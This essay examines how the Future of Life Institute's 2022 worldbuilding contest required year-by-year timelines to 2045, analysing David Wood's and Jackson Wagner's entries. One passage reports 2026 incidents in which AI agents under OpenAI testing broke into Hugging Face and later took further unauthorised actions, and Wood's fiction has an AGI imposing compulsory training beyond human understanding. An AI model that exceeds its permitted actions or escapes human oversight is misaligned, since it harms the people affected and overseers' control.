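# Year-by-year timelines in AI worldbuilding contests

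## What the 2022 contest required and why

Worldbuilding is the construction of a detailed, internally consistent imagined world, such as the setting of a novel or film. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, ran a contest that applied the practice to the real future. Entrants had to imagine a hopeful world in 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for at least five years. They also had to provide a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045.

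A dated timeline can show transition reasoning, in which earlier events, actors and obstacles explain why later events happen, or it can be a milestone list, in which the events do not explain one another. The two look similar on the page because both put sentences next to years. Not all contests require a year-by-year timeline, and one in 2026 asked for only three dates. Which of the two a yearly requirement encourages is an open question, but FLI's instructions to its entrants provide part of the answer.

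In the podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained worldbuilding using *Star Wars*, where faster-than-light travel is easy, AI is apparently hard, and the planets, politics and spaceships all have to fit such rules. Contest entrants had to follow the rules of our own world, so their 2045 had to obey the laws of physics and contain technology that could plausibly exist by then. On its contest page, *Worldbuilding competition*, FLI told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction and that they could depart from the most probable scenarios as long as the result was believable and consistent.

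Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, defined AGI in the interview as AI that is "at least as good as a human in every task". Aguirre added that machines could then do most jobs, including those we now call intellectual work.

### What FLI hoped to gain

The Future of Life Institute listed four goals when it announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum. It wanted people to think about the future more positively. It wanted ideas for its own policy work and for projects it might run or fund. It also hoped to find collaborators outside its existing network, especially creative people, and it wanted better ways of talking about risk.

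FLI set the last goal because it worried that vivid pictures of disaster make people react to the mere possibility of a bad outcome, ignore how probable it is, and come to oppose a technology altogether. Telling them that the risk can be reduced doesn't solve this, because they have no reason to accept any risk without some idea of what they stand to gain. FLI thought that too few people had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain.

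Aguirre argued for imagining hopeful futures by analogy with parenting. A parent who imagines only the terrible things that could happen to a child will keep the child safe from cars but miss opportunities. Similarly, he argued, a society with no picture of where it wants to go will drift wherever technology and markets take it. He proposed describing an attractive world two decades off and then asking "what would have to happen between now and then", a method futures researchers call backcasting. In technology24foryou's *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), a repost of an article from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Yelizarova argued that a hopeful future is harder to imagine than a dystopian one. Its author needs solutions to problems that a dystopia can leave unsolved, such as how governments avoid treating AGI as an arms race.

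The policy goal bears most directly on the timeline. FLI called the entries "roadmaps" from the present to 2045 and hoped that some of the steps on them would be worth advocating for now. The precedent it had in mind was the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a worldbuilding meeting with similar ground rules that it held in 2019 for some 40 or 50 people. That meeting produced the idea of AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their user's interest as a doctor or lawyer must. Aguirre said the idea led to two published papers. But the exercises he recalled from the summit were stories and role play, and his example of how worldbuilding produces such ideas was a person getting into a self-driving car and wondering who owns it and whether it spies on its passengers. His account is good evidence for having people imagine living through a future day in detail, but much weaker evidence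 for having them date the steps towards it.

### The ground rules and the entry

Every entry had to accept seven facts about its world:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady, though uneasy, balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
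- The world has had its troubles, but no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects look bright.

Yelizarova's reason for choosing the year was that most people now living could expect to see it. The other rules hold much of the present in place while AI changes. Replying to comments on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, an organiser called this "varying one thing at a time" and said it was not a claim about what was most likely. Several commenters doubted that such a familiar world could exist five years after AGI. On 21 January 2022, FLI added a note explaining that the rules were meant to shift entrants' attention to how exactly the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives.

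So FLI specified the ending and let entrants decide how the world got there. Aguirre acknowledged a tension between such a powerful technology and such a recognisable world, and he asked entrants to explain it: "part of the job is to figure out how did that happen". He wanted them to describe the course of events and the institutions that had made it possible, which amounts to asking for transition reasoning without using the term.

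An entry had four parts: the timeline; two "day in the life" stories of 750 to 1,000 words each, set somewhere in the world in 2045; answers to a set of prompts, most in under 250 words; and one original non-text piece, such as a picture, a video or music, with a limit of five minutes. FLI asked that the parts cohere. Its example was a story that mentions an institution or technology from the prompt answers. It gave no example involving the timeline.

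The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the contest on 1 January 2022 and closed it on 15 April. Its *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited writers, economists, scientists, students, filmmakers and science fiction enthusiasts to enter. The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. FLI chose 20 finalists in May and planned to name the winners on 15 June. That date seems to have slipped, since Wagner, one of the finalists, expected the results in "late June" (*Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*). The results were out by 30 June, when *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reported a second prize for the centre's joint team.

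FLI offered $20,000 to the winner, $10,000 to each of two runners-up, $2,000 to each of five third-place entries and $1,000 to each of ten fourth-place entries. The judges could also award up to five prizes of $2,000 for anything they particularly liked. These prizes total at most $70,000, less than the "$100,000+" that FLI advertised, because that total excludes a bonus for teams. FLI wanted people to work together, but splitting a fixed prize would discourage that, so it doubled the prize for a team of five. Each member then received two fifths of what a lone winner would have. If every prize doubled, the total would be $140,000, the maximum that technology24foryou reported.

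### What the timeline had to contain

The written rule required entrants to give at least two events (FLI's example was "X invented") and one data point ("GDP rises by 25%") for each year between 2022 and 2045. Yelizarova said in the interview that an event might be a new international agreement or institution, and that a data point is a number, such as a change in life expectancy.

The period from 2022 to 2045 has 24 years, counting both ends, so a full timeline has at least 48 events and 24 data points, or 72 items in all. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), from the blog of the entrant David Wood, contains a complete timeline with exactly 72 items. An entry that covered fewer than 23 years was judged at a disadvantage, and one that covered fewer than 10 was excluded. It is unclear why FLINchose 23 rather than 24. It may have allowed one blank year, or someone may have subtracted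 2022 from 2045 to count the years. An entrant could leave out 14 of the 24 years and still qualify with 20 events and 10 data points. The published rule did not specify which ten years to cover or require them to be spread out.

Under the ground rules, AGI has existed for at least five years in 2045, so it arrives by 2040 at the latest. A full timeline therefore includes at least five years wholly after AGI's arrival, 2041 to 2045, which require ten events and five data points. A timeline that places AGI in 2030 has fifteen such years. The form requires two events and one data point for the year AGI arrives, the same as for 2023. The years just before and after AGI's arrival, which were the subject of FLI's note of 21 January, get no more space than any others.

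Most importantly, FLI did not ask entrants to connect the events. An entrant could write "X invented" without explaining who invented X or why, who objected, or who paid for it. Forty-eight sentences like that and 24 unrelated statistics would have met the rule in full. Entrants were also free to explain each event within its sentence, and the organisers plainly hoped they would. Yelizarova expected three items a year to help with "the richness of the world" and with "thinking through how we've achieved certain things". Seventy-two items are bound to make a world look rich, but the format left it to entrants to think through how things were achieved.

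At least one team, CSER, set itself a much larger task than the rule required, which it described as a detailed timeline of how its world came to be. Namgyal and Hanschke, doctoral students in Bristol whose team won a third prize, recalled a different way of working. The team's five members met weekly and collected ideas for stories, events and answers on a shared online board. Early on, each of them wrote a story about their own life in 2045. They then spent one weekend polishing the parts and making them fit together. This was a sensible method for busy people, and it meant that they were already picturing 2045 while still drafting the events leading up to it.

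### Where the prompts ask how and why

The causal questions are in another part of the entry. FLI's forum announcement lists 14 prompts, nine of which contain an explicit "how" or "why". Entrants had to explain how their world had kept AGI safe, how it had avoided arms races and wars, and how advanced AI had changed how the United States, the EU and China make decisions (in at most 500 words). They also had to explain how wealth had come to be distributed as it was, how AI had solved a major problem, and how it had transformed a sector of their choice. For another prompt, they had to explain how and why the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20% had changed since 2022. Two more required the same for human rights, one for the United States and one for a second country. The other five could be answered with a description. They covered the number of leading AI systems, a new institution,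 a new technology other than AI, changes in governance, and the ways people find fulfilment.

Entrants tended to speak of 13 prompts. Namgyal and Hanschke mention "13 answers", and The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022) links to the think tank's replies to "13 questions". The questions are the same as those in the announcement, and only the numbering differs. Wood also posted his replies, in *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), where the twelfth question combines the two prompts on human rights that the announcement counts separately.

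This division means that a timeline may leave out an entrant's best explanations. The timeline didn't ask for reasons, so an entrant with a good account of how the world avoided an arms race would naturally put it in an answer to a prompt. The prompts didn't ask for dates, and the answers look back from 2045, so an entrant could write that public distrust faded, or that governments came to cooperate, without saying in which year this happened or what else was going on at the time. Yelizarova did suggest that people use their answers to shape the timeline, but connecting the two took extra work that the contest did not require.

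The organisers said little about whether the judges would reward that work. FLI's stated standards were that a world be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules. In the interview, Yelizarova said that the judges would take a month to choose 20 finalists, the public would then have a month to vote and comment, and the judges would use these reactions in ranking the finalists. According to Namgyal and Hanschke, the public was to say whether a world inspired them and whether they would like to live in it. A reader can answer both questions from the description of 2045 without looking at earlier years such as 2031. One commenter on the announcement urged FLI to tell entrants that it was cheating to reach a good ending through convenient assumptions. An organiser agreed that good outcomes due to "agency rather than luck" were the interesting ones and said that FLI would consider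 adjusting the rules. The commenter then suggested that FLI make realism a judging criterion and heavily mark down entries that relied on such assumptions.

### Four checks for a timeline

FLI published no test for whether a timeline explains its transitions or only lists milestones, so the four checks below come from outside FLI. All the examples are invented.

The most direct test is whether an entry names an earlier one as its cause. For example, a timeline might say "2029: A faulty AI system shuts the port of Rotterdam for nine days" and then "2030: The EU requires a licence for AI systems that run ports". A reader will probably connect the two, but the timeline doesn't state the link. The second entry would pass if it read "After the Rotterdam shutdown, the EU requires a licence". An entry can pass this test and still explain almost nothing, as in "The treaty leads to world peace".

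Swapping the dates of two entries tests whether their order matters. If "2027: Lab-grown beef goes on sale in Brazil" and "2034: The first hotel opens in orbit" can trade dates without anyone noticing, the dates are only guesses about timing. "2027: Twelve countries found an AI inspection agency" and "2034: The agency closes its first data centre" can't be swapped, because the agency has to exist before it can close anything. But a fixed order doesn't guarantee an explanation. A treaty with 20 members in one year and 40 in a later year passes this test, and we still don't know why anyone joined.

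Does anyone resist, and what overcomes them? Large changes have losers, who usually resist. "2033: Parliament introduces a four-day working week" mentions no opponent. A better version has two entries, "2031: Employers defeat a bill for a four-day week" and "2033: The bill passes after the unions accept a two-year pay freeze", because the employers block the change at first and a specific bargain then ends their opposition. An entry that mentions protesters who later "come round" gets half credit at best, because it doesn't say what overcame their resistance.

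The data points need a separate check that they follow from the events in topic, size and timing. If India introduces a carbon tax in 2030, for example, a 2031 data point on the share of the world's households that own a robot has nothing to do with the tax. A 4% fall in India's coal use would follow from it. An 80% fall within the year would be too large, because a new tax doesn't close most of a country's power stations in twelve months.

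The four checks cover a timeline's structure, not how probable its future is, so a timeline could pass all of them and still lead to an absurd future. They also apply only to the timeline as written. If an author explains an event only in answer to a prompt, the explanation counts in favour of the entry as a whole but not of its timeline.

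## David Wood's complete timeline, and how its first years compare with events

David Wood, a British futurist, co-founded the smartphone software company Symbian in 1998 and now chairs London Futurists, a discussion group. He submitted his contest entry on 11 April 2022 and published all of it on his blog, dw2, about five weeks later. Readers can therefore see, for each year, which changes Wood explains and which he gives only a date.

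### Turbulence, transformation, transcendence

According to *Mind phones, healthy 135-year olds, superintelligent AI that sets us lessons*, a repost of the timeline on another site, the video in Wood's entry presents turbulence, transformation and transcendence as three waves of change, but the timeline doesn't have these headings. In the prompt answers he posted on dw2, Wood calls the 2020s a decade of turbulence, which puts the first wave in 2022 to 2029. Transcendence could sensibly start in 2036, when the last prominent doubter accepts that AGI exists, which leaves 2030 to 2035 for transformation.

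In Wood's timeline, the 2020s are violent. In 2023, AI-driven fake news sets off riots that kill more than 10,000 people. In 2024, an offshoot of ISIS releases an engineered virus, and Iran and Israel fight a cyber war. Storms and floods kill tens of thousands in North America and Europe in 2025, followed by a hurried trial of reflecting sunlight from the stratosphere. North and South Korea exchange missiles in 2027, and in 2028 a dispute over Taiwan turns into a destructive cyber battle. Politics still improves. The G7 becomes the D16, a group of the world's 16 leading democracies. South Korea tries out a universal basic income, popular opposition brings down Russia's president, and the UK rejoins the EU.

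By 2030 the D16 has grown into the D40, with Russia as a member, and it adopts an "Index of Human Flourishing" as a more important measure than GDP. Over the next five years nanobots cure once-fatal diseases, an AI system discovers a new way of looking at mathematics, and the world begins to remove more greenhouse gas from the air than it emits.

After 2036, nearly everyone takes anti-ageing drugs. People communicate by thought, swap their organs for better synthetic ones and take family holidays on the Moon. In 2045, a person frozen ten years earlier comes back to life, and AGI decodes messages from other civilisations on their way to meet us.

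### Where AGI arrives

No entry records the creation of AGI. In 2033 an AI system passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, and its common sense and answers to moral dilemmas impress its critics. In 2034 the D40, by now the D90, agrees to enforce rules against the accidental creation of dangerous AGI. In 2036 the last major sceptic, a philosophy professor at an Ivy League university, concedes that AGI exists, and the pope gives his blessing. AGI must therefore have appeared in 2036 or a little earlier, but Wood doesn't say who built it, where, or whether anyone tried to stop them.

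In 2037 AGI convinces people that it isn't sentient. In 2038 it improves itself until its IQ has effectively risen a hundredfold, well beyond what any human observer can follow. The timeline covers this transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which researchers call takeoff, in one entry. The rest of that entry describes the teaching materials that AGI writes to help people keep up. The year's data point is that 0.1% of the world's population considers itself opposed to AGI.

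In 2039 AGI sets up compulsory "vital training" for everyone over ten, seven hours a day on 72 days a year, so that people keep their survival skills. In *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045*, Wood (2022) adds that people who don't attend or who do badly lose privileges, so they travel more slowly and eat slightly less tasty food. The AGI is by then beyond human understanding, and nobody in the timeline or the story minds that it controls how fast people travel.

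Wood's timeline dates AGI earlier than he expects it, because the contest's ground rules required it by 2040. In *The Singularity Principles*, a London Futurists podcast episode about his book, he put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. He also doubts that anyone can date it with confidence. In *The question of urgency*, a chapter of the book posted on the political website Transpolitica, he asks readers to suppose that AI still lacks seven human abilities and that researchers set out to supply one of them. They may fail, they may gain several of the others along with it, or they may gain only that one and still have six to go. Nobody can tell in advance which of these will happen, or therefore how many years AGI will take.

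The same chapter lists three abilities that AI lacked when Wood wrote it: learning a concept from a few examples, common sense, and telling a cause from a correlation. Only common sense appears in the timeline, in 2033. In Wood's defence, AGI may not arrive on a single date. His answers describe the leading AI systems trading services with one another until, by the 2040s, nobody can sensibly tell them apart, and such a gradual process is hard to list as dated events. But even a gradual process has stages, and between the Turing test of 2033 and the professor's surrender in 2036, the timeline's only AI events are a bestselling novel and an Oscar-winning film.

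### The events by kind

The table below sorts all 48 events by type. An invention is the first appearance of a technology, a discovery or a feat by an AI system. A social change is the spread of a technology, habit or belief through the population. Political events happen inside one country, while treaties and institutions bind several countries or everyone. An event with several parts is classified by what triggers it, so the Korean missile exchange is a crisis even though it ends in a change of regime.

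| Kind of event | 2022–2029 | 2030–2035 | 2036–2045 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| Social change | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Crisis | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Treaty or institution | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Political event | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All events | 16 | 12 | 20 | 48 |

Another reader would classify a few of these events differently. The approval of metformin, a diabetes drug, as an anti-ageing medicine counts here as an invention but is also a government decision, and the first people to reach 125 and 135 count as social changes because no other category fits better. Reclassifying them would not alter the overall pattern, in which inventions and social changes make up almost two thirds of all events and nearly all of those in the timeline's last ten years.

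The timeline's last crisis comes in 2028, its last political event in 2033, and its last agreement between governments in 2034. The only institution founded after that is the training scheme, which AGI sets up by itself. No government acts in the timeline after AGI arrives. Wood keeps the years around AGI's arrival peaceful by placing the crises in the 2020s.

### The checks applied to 2032–2034

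The three years before AGI's likely arrival are a good place to try the four checks (stated causes, fixed order, resistance overcome, and statistics that follow from events), since a good deal has to go right in them. Their contents are:

- **2032:** A woman becomes the first person to reach 125, and a few "naturality advocates" briefly disrupt her party. The D40 countries set up a "trustable monitoring system" to reduce existential risks, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction. 35.7% of the world's people live in full democracies.
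- **2033:** For the first time since the 1850s, the US president is neither a Republican nor a Democrat. An AI system passes the Turing test. 58% of working-age Americans neither have a job nor want one.
- **2034:** The D90 agrees to impose the Singularity Principles, Wood's own recommendations for managing powerful technologies. Factories that build things atom by atom come of age. Net removals of greenhouse gas reach 10 billion tonnes.

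Wood doesn't name an earlier event as the cause of any of these six, but he does give two of them a purpose. The monitoring system is there to reduce risks, and the D90 acts to prevent dangerous AGI. The timeline does contain plausible causes. The engineered virus of 2024 would be a good reason for monitoring. In 2025 more US states adopt ranked choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. This helps third parties to grow, which could explain the president of 2033. Wood makes that last connection in his prompt answers, but not in the timeline.

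The order of events is partly fixed. The D40 has to exist before it can become the D90, and rules against accidentally creating AGI have to come before AGI. Because of the American electoral calendar, the new president can only take office in 2033. But the 125th birthday and the Turing test could swap places, and the atomic factories could come several years earlier or later.

Wood's timeline includes hardly any resistance. The naturality advocates chant at a party and have little public support, so nobody has to win them over. A surveillance system across 40 countries meets no objection. In 2034 the D90 agrees to impose the principles "vigorously", which suggests that some people are unwilling to follow them, but the entry doesn't identify them.

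The statistics are the weakest part of the timeline. In 2027, 9.2% of the world's people lived in full democracies, so the figure for 2032 implies an increase of roughly two billion people in five years. The only countries that turn towards democracy in the timeline before then are Russia, its neighbours and perhaps North Korea, which together have a few hundred million people. China can't make up the difference, because Wood's answers place its reforms in the mid-2030s. The rest would have to come from India and several other large countries, which the timeline doesn't mention.

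The greenhouse gas figure has a similar problem. Net emissions fall by 12 billion tonnes between 2026 and 2030, from 59 billion to 47 billion. Over the next four years they fall by 57 billion tonnes, to about minus 10 billion. The atomic factories might account for some of this reduction, but they mature only in 2034, when it is already complete.

### The other 21 years

Wood's timeline attributes only one of its 48 events to an event from an earlier year. In 2043, new philosophical and mystical systems become popular because people have been meeting the founders of religions in virtual reality, which became possible in 2041. Knowing what caused AGI, the D16 or the end of farming animals for meat would have been more useful.

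Wood does connect things within entries. Around ten of the sixteen events before 2030 include both a cause and its effect. In his entry on the weather of 2025, for example, the storms lead to the stratospheric trial, the trial to political disagreement, and the disagreement to renewed determination to act on climate change. Only about five of the 32 events after 2030 include both, although the world has become stranger by then and needs more explanation.

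All six crises also leave the world wiser. People learn about flawed financial systems from a cryptocurrency's collapse, the riots create interest in the Singularity Principles, and the missiles lead to friendship between the Koreas. This reflects a fairly common theory of history, in which disaster produces resolve, but Wood's own timeline contains a counterexample. After the virus and the cyber war of 2024, countries commit themselves to preventing any recurrence. Four years later they fight another cyber battle, and then commit themselves "more seriously than before". The timeline doesn't explain why the second commitment should hold when the first didn't, and that explanation would be more useful than either date.

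Roughly half of the events belong to a sequence with a fixed order. For example, the D16 becomes the D40 and then the D90, and scientists revive a frozen mammal before anyone revives a frozen human. The other events, such as the UK's return to the EU, the flying cars and the holidays on the Moon, could be moved to other years.

Doubters appear in a handful of the timeline's entries, but they doubt that a machine is clever or that people should live so long, and nobody fights to protect a livelihood. No farmers protest as the share of habitable land used to rear animals for food falls from 38% to 4% in the ten years to 2035. There have also been no strikes by 2040, when 96% of working-age Americans neither work nor look for work.

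Wood uses the data points better than the rule required. Of the 24, 20 belong to eight series that he updates at intervals, so a reader can follow full democracies through four dates and joblessness through three. The series also show where steps are missing. In 2029, one person in 100,000 has arranged to be frozen after death. By 2036, 24% of the world's population has, a 24,000-fold increase in seven years, although nobody revives even a mouse until 2042. The timeline doesn't include whatever event persuaded almost two billion people to sign up.

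Dates also expose contradictions. *A day in the life of Patricia, 2045* (Wood, 2022) follows the timeline with some care. A 115-year-old woman wakes to the AI-written hit song of 2026, talks to her family by the mind phone of 2040 and meets a simulation of her dead husband, using technology from 2041. The other story fits less well. Its 85-year-old character, who is about to have a child, calls artificial wombs "completely reliable" in 2045, but in the timeline the first baby is born from one only in 2044. In the story, rejuvenation therapies have also been in wide use for fifteen years, but the timeline dates their wide use to 2038. These slips are small, but nobody could have found them without the dates, which is a point in favour of FLI's requirement.

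### Where Wood explains AI safety

The first prompt asked how the world had kept AGI safe. Wood's answer is a "Global AGI safety project", which he calls "one of the most momentous and challenging in human history". The project isn't in the timeline, but the Singularity Principles at its centre appear there twice, in 2023, when the riots create interest in them, and in 2034, when the D90 decides to impose them. The timeline doesn't explain what the principles are or what happened to them between those years.

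According to the answers on dw2, a shared fear of catastrophe brings even ideological enemies together for regular reviews of progress on the principles. From the late 2020s, developers program every advanced AI system not to seize or manipulate resources belonging to another, which stops the strongest system from taking over the rest. Narrow AI systems monitor the world for prohibited weapons and technologies. The public distrusts this surveillance at first but gradually accepts it as demonstrations show that the software gives no unfair advantage to anyone with access to the data. Any group, inside or outside the D90, that tries to get around the principles faces sanctions severe enough to shut it down.

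This is much closer to transition reasoning, with opponents, a reason why they give way, and a penalty for cheating. Wood also gives a rationale for the D16, which he designed to act where a veto would have blocked the United Nations. But the answers lack a sequence. They don't explain where the shared fear of AI comes from, although the timeline's riots of 2023 are a plausible source. Wood had most or all of the sequence in mind, since the two documents together lead from the riots to the fear, then to the principles, and then to the monitoring system and the D90's sanctions.

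Wood also sets out 21 principles in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*. They cover the goals of a technology, the features of a good technical solution, responsible development, and enforcement. Most are general advice, such as "reject opacity" and "anticipate fat tails" (rare but extreme outcomes). The enforcement principles are more demanding. In Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*, Wood argues that developers who can't follow the principles, and can't fix the problem, should halt work until they can. He compares this to Toyota, where workers could pull a cord to stop the production line when they noticed a fault. He expects companies to resist, since they have enormous sums at stake, keep their plans secret and can buy the support of "tame politicians". He thinks democratic politics backed by public opinion can overcome them, as when the United States used anti-trust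 laws from the 1890s onwards to break the power of railway, steel and oil companies.

That passage would easily pass the check on resistance, because it names the losers, describes their weapons and gives a historical example of their defeat. The timeline gives the corresponding event only one sentence, about the D90. Wood could have written more, as he did for the virus and the cyber war of 2024, which get four sentences.

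The 2034 entry also skips a difficulty that Wood discusses elsewhere. To stop people from creating AGI by accident, an inspector has to know which research might lead to it. In Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, Wood calls this the crux of the uncertainty, because experts disagree about which current lines of AI development could unexpectedly produce general AI. The D90 may not have settled the question, since AGI appears within two years of the ban on dangerous versions, and the timeline leaves open whether it came from a licensed project or an accident that ended well.

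The reasoning behind Wood's safety account predates the contest. He first published the Singularity Principles in his 2021 book *Vital Foresight*, and he was finishing a second book about them when he entered. One sentence in his prompt answers, about the public coming to accept surveillance, is nearly identical to one in Transpolitica's *Key success factors*. The contest gave him a reason to attach dates to some of this reasoning.

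The timeline and the answers contain little about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The closest they come is the programmed rule about resources and the good impression that an AI system's moral judgements make in 2033. This is partly deliberate. In *Pre-publication review*, Wood (2022) warned readers not to expect an ingenious technical design to solve the problem alone, because a full solution also needs suitable incentives, laws and political oversight. His podcast co-host, the writer Calum Chace, was only partly convinced by the book. When Wood proposed on London Futurists that humanity should make rapid progress in moral philosophy to know what to ask of AGI, Chace replied that people could not hope to settle their moral debates before AGI arrived, so the plan came down to luck. Wood pointed to the Universal Declaration of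 Human Rights as proof that broad agreement is possible. In the timeline, the D40 agrees on an updated declaration in 2030, but the entry doesn't describe how the 40 countries reached agreement.

### The entries for 2022–2026 beside events

The first five years of the timeline are almost over. The Future of Life Institute told entrants that they were not making predictions, so there is no point in marking Wood's dates right or wrong. For example, he has a major "stablecoin", a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, collapse in 2022 with wide repercussions. TerraUSD did collapse that May, four weeks after he submitted the timeline and days before he published it, but marking the date correct would mean little because no later event in the timeline depends on the collapse. It is more useful to compare the kinds of event he imagined with the kinds that occurred.

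Wood's timeline omits Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began the largest war in Europe since 1945 on 24 February 2022, more than six weeks before he submitted. The timeline does mention Russia in 2026, when its president falls, and in 2030, when it joins the D40. The ground rules may well explain the omission, since they allowed no major wars, and an entrant who recorded a large one in the first year would have had to argue about whether it counted as "major". In his answers, Wood describes the 2020s as years in which conflict several times came close to turning from cold to hot, although it had already turned hot in Ukraine.

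In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use. No event in Wood's 24-year timeline resembles that release. His AI systems write a song, pass a test or discover a theorem, but he never names a company that built one, or gives a launch date, price or rival product. His prompt answers do mention "the Alphabet AGI" and "the Tencent AGI", and his book describes companies and states competing for an advantage in AI. But his dated events leave out commercial competition, which he thought was driving AI forward.

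In Wood's timeline, governments accept rules for AI after 10,000 people have died. ChatGPT led them to pay attention before any comparable disaster. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England, in response to what the new systems could do and to warnings about what might come next. Wood's timeline includes no such meeting held in anticipation of harm.

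Wood's AI event for 2026 is the hit song. In reality, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it stopped training its latest models after its agents took further unauthorised actions, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

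In Wood's timeline, no AI system does something its operators have forbidden, unless one reads the fake news of 2023 that way, and no developer stops work. The timeline also lacks the repetition seen at OpenAI, which had an incident, paused, resumed and then paused again. Its nearest equivalent is the pair of cyber conflicts in 2024 and 2028.

Wood's agreements also differ from the real ones. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A few days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Wood's agreements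 are between friendly democracies, and they grow from 16 members to 40 and then 90 without anyone leaving. His timeline has no weak agreement that somebody might later strengthen, and none between a government and the companies it would like to restrain. China does not appear by name in any of the 48 events, although its balance with the United States and the EU was one of FLI's ground rules.

The format may partly explain this. An entrant who lists only the required two events per year has no room for a pause, an accord and a dialogue that all happen in one September, and will naturally choose the events that seem biggest in advance, such as a hit song by a machine rather than a two-week pause in training. But Wood knew about the messier possibilities when he wrote. The contents list of the book he was finishing that spring includes sections headed "No off switch", "Escaping from confinement"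 and "Halt development if principles are not upheld", and he didn't assign any of these to a year in his timeline.

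## Jackson Wagner's entry: better government before AGI

David Wood's timeline dates every event but rarely gives a cause. Jackson Wagner, an American aerospace engineer interested in forecasting, entered the same contest with a theory of how one change would lead to the next. In his world, governments first become much better at making decisions, which lets them cope with the danger of AGI.

The entry, "Peace Through Prophecy", won a second prize. Wagner made it with Holly Oatley, who wrote the stories, and Diana Gurvich, who painted a mural of the world's history. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, set out the reasoning behind it a month after the contest closed. The team later discussed it in the first episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast series about eight of the entries. Wagner's essay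 contains his answers to eight of the 14 prompts but not the yearly timeline, which is on the contest's website. The assessment below covers only those eight answers and the podcast interview, and the timeline may supply connections that they lack.

Wagner's starting point was Covid-19. He quotes the essayist Gwern, who called the pandemic "x-risk on easy mode", meaning an easy version of a threat to humanity's survival. Experts had predicted it for decades, it moved slowly, and cheap measures could stop it, yet most governments handled it badly. Gwern concluded that any AI takeoff quicker than several decades would be too fast for human institutions to handle. Many writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, therefore leave governments out of their plans. They want someone to build an aligned AI far more intelligent than people and then use it to prevent dangerous rivals. Wagner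 calls that a decent Plan A and offers his entry as a Plan B, in which governments coordinate to allow more time for the technical work.

### Betting on policies

A prediction market lets people trade shares in an outcome. If a share pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing if she loses, a price of 40 cents in effect puts her chance of winning at 40%. In the interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, Wagner explained that someone who puts her chance at 60% should buy, since by that estimate each 40-cent share is worth 60 cents on average. The purchase also pushes the price up a little, so the trader's knowledge becomes part of the forecast.

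The host asked why a crowd should be right about something like economic policy, where a price might only be an average of opinions. Wagner replied that a market gives some opinions more weight, because people who know little tend to stay out, while people who have built computer models or simply feel sure bet more money. Confident traders can be wrong, but those who are often wrong lose money and have less to bet next time.

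Futarchy applies such markets to government. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it more than 20 years ago, with a motto that the Tony Blair Institute quotes, "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters choose what to measure, such as life expectancy. Traders then bet on what will happen to that measure if a proposed law passes and if it doesn't. If the forecast is better with the law, the government adopts it. Bets on the adopted policy pay out once people observe the results, according to LessWrong's definition.

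In Wagner's version of the United States, people still elect representatives, but Congress no longer passes laws or budgets directly. Instead, it debates and adjusts a weighted index of life expectancy, social trust, GDP and other measures. If traders expect a law to raise the index, it passes automatically, as long as it is easy to understand, respects rights and stays within a few other basic limits.

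Under liquid democracy, a voter can hand her vote to someone whose judgement she trusts, who can pass it on to someone else, and she can take it back whenever she likes. Wagner lists it among his mechanisms but relies mostly on futarchy, and none of his eight answers describes a country that uses liquid democracy.

### From a Chinese campaign to the Delhi Accords

In his guide to the finalists, Wagner condensed the entry into three steps: better ways of deciding, their spread from country to country, and joint action on AI. The essay has a longer chain, with three exact dates:

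1. In 2024 China encourages its local governments to automate administration with AI. Most provinces make modest changes, similar to Estonia's digital public services. A few go further and use AI to set certain tax rates, to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or to support prediction markets.
2. The experiments go better than expected. Neighbouring cities and then rival superpowers copy them in the hope of the same economic growth.
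3. Each reform makes the next one easier. A new prediction market might favour replacing the American electoral college with a national popular vote, for example. Soon most of the world has experimental institutions.
4. In the 2030s governments grow worried about AI, nationalise most of the leading laboratories and start to restrict access to supercomputers. They also rush AI into their armed forces and pay too little attention to alignment.
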